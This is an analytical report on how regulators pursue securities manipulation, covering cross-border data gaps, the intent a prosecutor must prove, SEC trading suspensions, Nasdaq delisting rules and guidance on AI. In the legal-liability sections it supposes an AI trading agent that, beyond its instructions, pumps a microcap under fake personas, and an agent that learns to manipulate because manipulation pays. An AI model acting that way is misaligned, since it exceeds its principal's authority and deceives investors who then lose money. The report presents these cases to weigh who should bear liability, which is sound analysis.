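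Foreign brokers are a bigger gap. A broker in Asia may trade for thousands of clients through one account at an American firm, and the American database then lists only one customer. To learn who placed an order, the SEC has to ask the foreign broker or its regulator. Most securities regulators have signed an agreement to share such information, but Chinese law forbids people in China from giving securities records to foreign regulators without official permission.

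Hong Kong has closed part of this gap in its own market. Since March 2023, brokers there have had to attach a code for the individual client to orders on the local exchange. That doesn't help the SEC with orders the same clients send to Nasdaq. The audit trail also doesn't cover crypto exchanges, where investigators depend on public blockchains and whatever records the companies hand over.

Because manipulators are often out of reach, regulators most need to act quickly to freeze their money. In October 2019, the SEC (2019) obtained an emergency freeze on the assets of 18 traders, most of them in China, whom it accused of manipulating more than 3,000 US-listed securities. The SEC (2022) later won judgments against 16 of them and ten people or firms that had received proceeds. The judgments totaled over $75 million, more than twice the $35 million in illegal profits, but a US judgment is hard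 to collect from a bank account in mainland China.

Settlements may recover only a small part of the money. In the Enzolytics penny-stock case, the SEC alleges that 12 defendants hid their control of a company's shares and sold them to the public for about $92 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026), the first two defendants to settle will pay a total of about $1.95 million, roughly 2% of the alleged proceeds. Ten defendants remain, so the final share could be much higher.

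### What a regulator has to prove

Rule 10b-5, the main US securities fraud rule, covers false statements and deceptive schemes connected with buying or selling a security. The SEC has to prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness. It doesn't have to show that anyone believed the lie or lost money. Investors who sue for damages have to show both.

Other rules demand different proof:

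| Rule | What it prohibits | State of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Deception connected with trading a security | Intent or extreme recklessness |
| US Securities Act, sections 17(a)(2) and (3) | Certain misleading statements and practices in the sale of securities | Negligence is enough |
| US Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Trades that move a price or create active trading | Purpose of getting others to trade |
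| EU and UK Market Abuse Regulations | Spreading false or misleading information, including rumours | The person knew, or should have known, that it was false |
| China's Futures and Derivatives Law, article 16 | Making up or spreading false or misleading information that disrupts the futures market | The article doesn't specify one |

The SEC often charges several of these together. Amyot reports that the case against 17 alleged ramp-and-dump traders includes section 17(a)(3), so the SEC could still win on that charge by proving only carelessness. Criminal prosecutors can't rely on carelessness and must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

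American prosecutors have struggled when a manipulator trades without saying anything false. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of a crypto token called MNGO, which raised the value of his position on Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by software. He then borrowed more than $100 million against that position and a second one. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation, but in May 2025 a judge overturned the verdict. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* explains that the judge agreed he had manipulated the price. But prosecutors had brought the manipulation charges in the wrong district, and the fraud charge failed because the platform had no borrowing rules that he could have falsely claimed to follow.

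Astroturfing is easier to prosecute in this respect because a fake persona is itself a false statement. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in the Atlas Trading case also made it less important whether the victims received shares at the market price.

European rules depend less on the trader's intent. They prohibit trades that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about a price, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. They also explicitly prohibit scalping, in which someone praises a stock without disclosing a holding and then profits from the effect on its price, so regulators there have a simpler case against it. Criminal charges in Britain still require a knowing or reckless falsehood, or dishonest concealment of the facts.

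China's law goes further and punishes publishing false information whether or not the writer traded or the price moved. Sun Zheyuan, the soda-ash trader, broke article 16 by publishing the articles, and his trades mattered mainly for calculating what he owed. 金融界 reports that the regulator discovered the offence within two years, soon enough to punish it.

### Who intended it?

Someone who asks an LLM for lies about a company and posts them is in the same legal position as someone who wrote the lies himself. The US Supreme Court held in Janus (2011) that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. In Lorenzo (2019), it held that a banker who emailed investors statements from his boss that he knew were false had taken part in a fraudulent scheme, even though he wasn't their maker.

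Bai Yaohua, a Chinese lawyer quoted by 金融界, says that AI has no legal personality, so its user bears the consequences of what it writes. In his view, regulators should look at what the person intended and published, regardless of the technology that produced the text.

People who believe what an LLM tells them are harder to punish. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a small company, receives an invented report of a takeover and posts it without checking. In China, this can lead to a fine. In Europe, liability depends on whether the person should have known the report was false, and a court might expect more of a professional analyst than of a retired teacher. In the United States, the SEC would probably lose a case under Rule 10b-5 unless the person had ignored obvious signs that the report was false.

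Carelessness with an agent raises similar problems on a larger scale. A trader might give an agent a brokerage account, a social-media account and an instruction to make money. The agent might then buy a microcap and praise it under ten names, which the trader didn't ask for and may not have known about. But if a broker or platform had already warned the trader, as brokers allegedly warned Patel, letting the agent continue would look like recklessness. A written instruction such as "make people buy this" would be even stronger evidence, and the agent's logs may preserve it.

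Legal scholars disagree about how much the law should adapt when no such evidence exists. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Yavar Bathaee (2018) argued that intent tests break down when nobody can explain why a program acted. He proposed a sliding scale based on how closely people supervise the program and how well they can understand it. He rejected strict liability, under which operators would pay for any harm regardless of fault, because it would discourage smaller firms from using AI.

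In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted that way, rather than by the program's state of mind. They would hold the people who build and deploy the AI responsible. Regulators could apply this approach without understanding the model. But nobody has settled what reasonable care means for someone who switches on a broker's ready-made agent, and that person may not be able to pay for the harm.

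The hardest case is an agent that learns to manipulate because manipulation is profitable. Byrd tried to produce one in simulation, with weak results. Section 9(a)(2) requires a purpose of getting others to trade, and in this case no person has that purpose. Daniel Fischel and David Ross (1991), in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?*, thought that real trades can be identified as manipulative only by the trader's bad intent. They concluded that the law shouldn't ban manipulative trades at all, partly because pushing up a price by buying usually loses money. On that view, an agent that only trades can't manipulate.

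Steve Thel's *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1994) argues that traders can profit from moving a price when something else they own depends on it. Eisenberg's loans worked this way. An AI agent could find the same opportunity without understanding that it was doing anything wrong, and the sellers and lenders on the other side would lose just as much.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the law should blame people or protect prices. A ban that depends on blame will miss the learning agent, but one that depends on effects will sometimes punish a trader whose large, honest order moved a thin market. Posts are easier to judge than trades because a regulator can check whether a claim about a company is false without asking what anyone intended.

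A third approach is to require controls and punish those who lack them. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody had meant to disrupt the market, but the SEC fined Knight $12 million because it lacked the safeguards required of brokers with direct access to exchanges. This approach works for registered firms, which regulators can inspect, but it doesn't reach an anonymous person running a downloaded model at home.

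### Suspending a stock

The SEC announced its Cross-Border Task Force in September 2025. According to the SEC (2025), the task force focuses on foreign-based companies, on pump-and-dumps and ramp-and-dumps, and on the auditors and underwriters who help those companies reach American investors. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) calls trading suspensions the task force's most visible tool.

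The SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days without proving that anyone broke the law. On September 26, 2025, it suspended trading in Smart Digital and QMMM, a digital marketing company whose shares had risen by nearly 1,000% in less than three weeks. By mid-November it had suspended trading in ten companies based in Asia, four of them in Hong Kong, according to Law360's *Why Foreign Cos. Should Prep for Increased SEC Oversight* (2025). In its orders, the SEC blamed "unknown persons" who had recommended the shares on social media. It could therefore act without knowing who wrote the posts or whether a person wrote them.

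The SEC (2026) counts 13 trading suspensions over suspected manipulation of Asia-based companies in the year to September 2026. Two more in the previous fiscal year bring the total to 15. The SEC had suspended eleven companies by early December 2025 but suspended only three in the first seven months of 2026. Manipulators may have been scared off or moved to quieter methods, or the SEC may have become more selective. The schemes alleged against the 17 traders ran until early 2026, so the suspensions didn't stop everyone immediately. In October, the SEC suspended trading in TJGC Group without giving reasons in its notice (*SEC Suspends Trading in TJGC Group Limited*, 2026).

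A suspension does the most good before the manipulators have sold, because it traps their shares as well. In the CTRL Group case, the price jumped on June 3, 2025, and the accounts had finished selling on June 5. A suspension on the evening of June 3 would have trapped at least the three accounts that sold everything on June 5, but also everyone who had bought that day. A suspension a week later would have protected only people who might still have bought.

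These suspensions protect investors but also harm innocent shareholders. Bloomberg Government found that the exchanges had followed nearly all of the first 14 suspensions with their own open-ended halts, so even long-term holders who had never seen a promotion couldn't sell. The companies may be innocent too, yet Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026) warns that a company targeted by strangers may face lawsuits and SEC inquiries as a suspected wrongdoer. Cooley is a law firm that advises such companies, but the wording of the orders supports its point, because they don't accuse the companies.

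### Keeping fragile stocks off the exchange

Nasdaq has also made it harder for easily manipulated companies to get and keep a listing. Since December 2025, it has been able to refuse a company that meets every stated requirement, according to Securities Law Blog's *Tally Of NASDAQ Rule Changes And Proposals*. Companies that qualify on their income have needed at least $15 million worth of freely tradable public shares since January 2026, up from $5 million or $8 million, according to CRI's *What Public Companies and IPO Candidates Need to Know*.

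The new minimum may not have stopped CTRL Group, which sold about 4 million shares to the public at $4 each, or $16 million. Nasdaq also proposed to delist companies immediately if the total value of their listed shares stays below $5 million. CTRL Group's 15.3 million shares were still worth about $7.7 million after the price fell to $0.50.

In June 2026, the SEC approved a rule that lets Nasdaq delist a stock after the SEC suspends trading in it, even if people unconnected to the company manipulated the stock and the company meets all other listing standards. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026) lists the factors Nasdaq will consider, including social-media promotion, the company's advisers, and whether foreign laws would obstruct an investigation. A company can appeal the decision.

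Several commenters objected that the proposal would penalise blameless companies and their shareholders. The Small Public Company Coalition wrote that it "punishes the victim" and gives Nasdaq too much discretion. Nasdaq answered that its numerical standards don't capture manipulation by outsiders, and that a stock outsiders can manipulate probably has too little genuine trading to belong on the exchange.

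Nasdaq is probably right about the stock, since thinly traded stocks take little money to pump. But delisting usually moves shareholders to an over-the-counter market, which has fewer buyers and where about half of the SEC's manipulation cases in the 1990s took place. The rule mainly protects future investors and leaves current ones worse off.

### Looking for cases among small investors

In July 2026, the SEC created a Retail Fraud Working Group to find frauds against ordinary investors, including pump-and-dumps. The SEC (2026) says the group will look for cases itself instead of waiting for complaints. The group will use data from across the agency and coordinate with foreign regulators, according to Morrison Foerster. Gibson Dunn describes it as a revival of a group from the first Trump administration.

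Neither group has published a measure of how much manipulation it has prevented. The SEC's overall figures don't help much, because the drop in standalone enforcement actions from 303 in fiscal 2025 to 235 in fiscal 2026 may reflect its stated focus on more serious cases. It is also too early to judge the groups by their lawsuits, which can take years to produce, since the older group, the Cross-Border Task Force, is only about fifteen months old.

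The SEC also pursues manipulation that involves no persuasion. In June, it settled a case against a California day trader accused of making $1.3 million by placing deceptive orders in more than 150 thinly traded foreign stocks (SEC, 2026).

### Guidance on AI and social media

Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones:

| Regulator | Guidance | What it means for firms and promoters |
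| --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA | Notice on LLMs (June 2024) and a warning about AI agents (December 2025) | Brokers must supervise AI under the same rules as other tools, and watch for agents that exceed their authority |
| FCA, the UK's financial regulator | Guidance on social-media promotions (March 2024) | Even a meme can count as a financial promotion, and an unapproved one can be a crime |
| ESMA, the EU's securities regulator | Warning about investment tips on social media (February 2024) and statement on AI (May 2024) | People who post tips may need to disclose their interests, and firms' boards answer for decisions made with AI |
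| IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators | Reports on AI (March 2025) and on financial influencers (May 2025) | Recommendations to national regulators, with no binding force |
| SFC, Hong Kong's securities regulator | Circular on generative AI (November 2024) | Licensed firms must treat AI investment advice as high-risk and have a person check it |

These documents should reduce accidents at licensed firms, but they do little about personas run by unlicensed operators. A promoter posing as an adviser is already breaking several laws, so another notice gives that person no new reason to stop.

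In June 2025, the FCA and regulators in several other countries ran a joint operation against influencers who illegally promoted financial products. The FCA reported three arrests and more than 650 requests to remove social-media content. These figures don't show whether fewer people lost money. Influencers who use their own names are also much easier to find than the people behind fake personas.

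Stricter rules on speech also affect honest people. If posters must check every claim they share, a small investor who repeats a mistaken rumour faces the same threat as someone who invented it, and may decide not to discuss the company at all. People who criticise a company publicly would have particular reason to worry, because the company may call their claims false. EU law makes some allowance for press freedom in cases involving journalists, but most people on stock forums aren't journalists.

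Regulators could limit the damage by first pursuing people who traded against their own advice. In brokerage records, an honest enthusiast who keeps holding a stock after praising it looks quite different from a promoter who sells while others buy. But this approach would leave out the Chinese writers who spread AI-written rumours for advertising income. Investors can lose money trading on those rumours even though the writers never owned a share.
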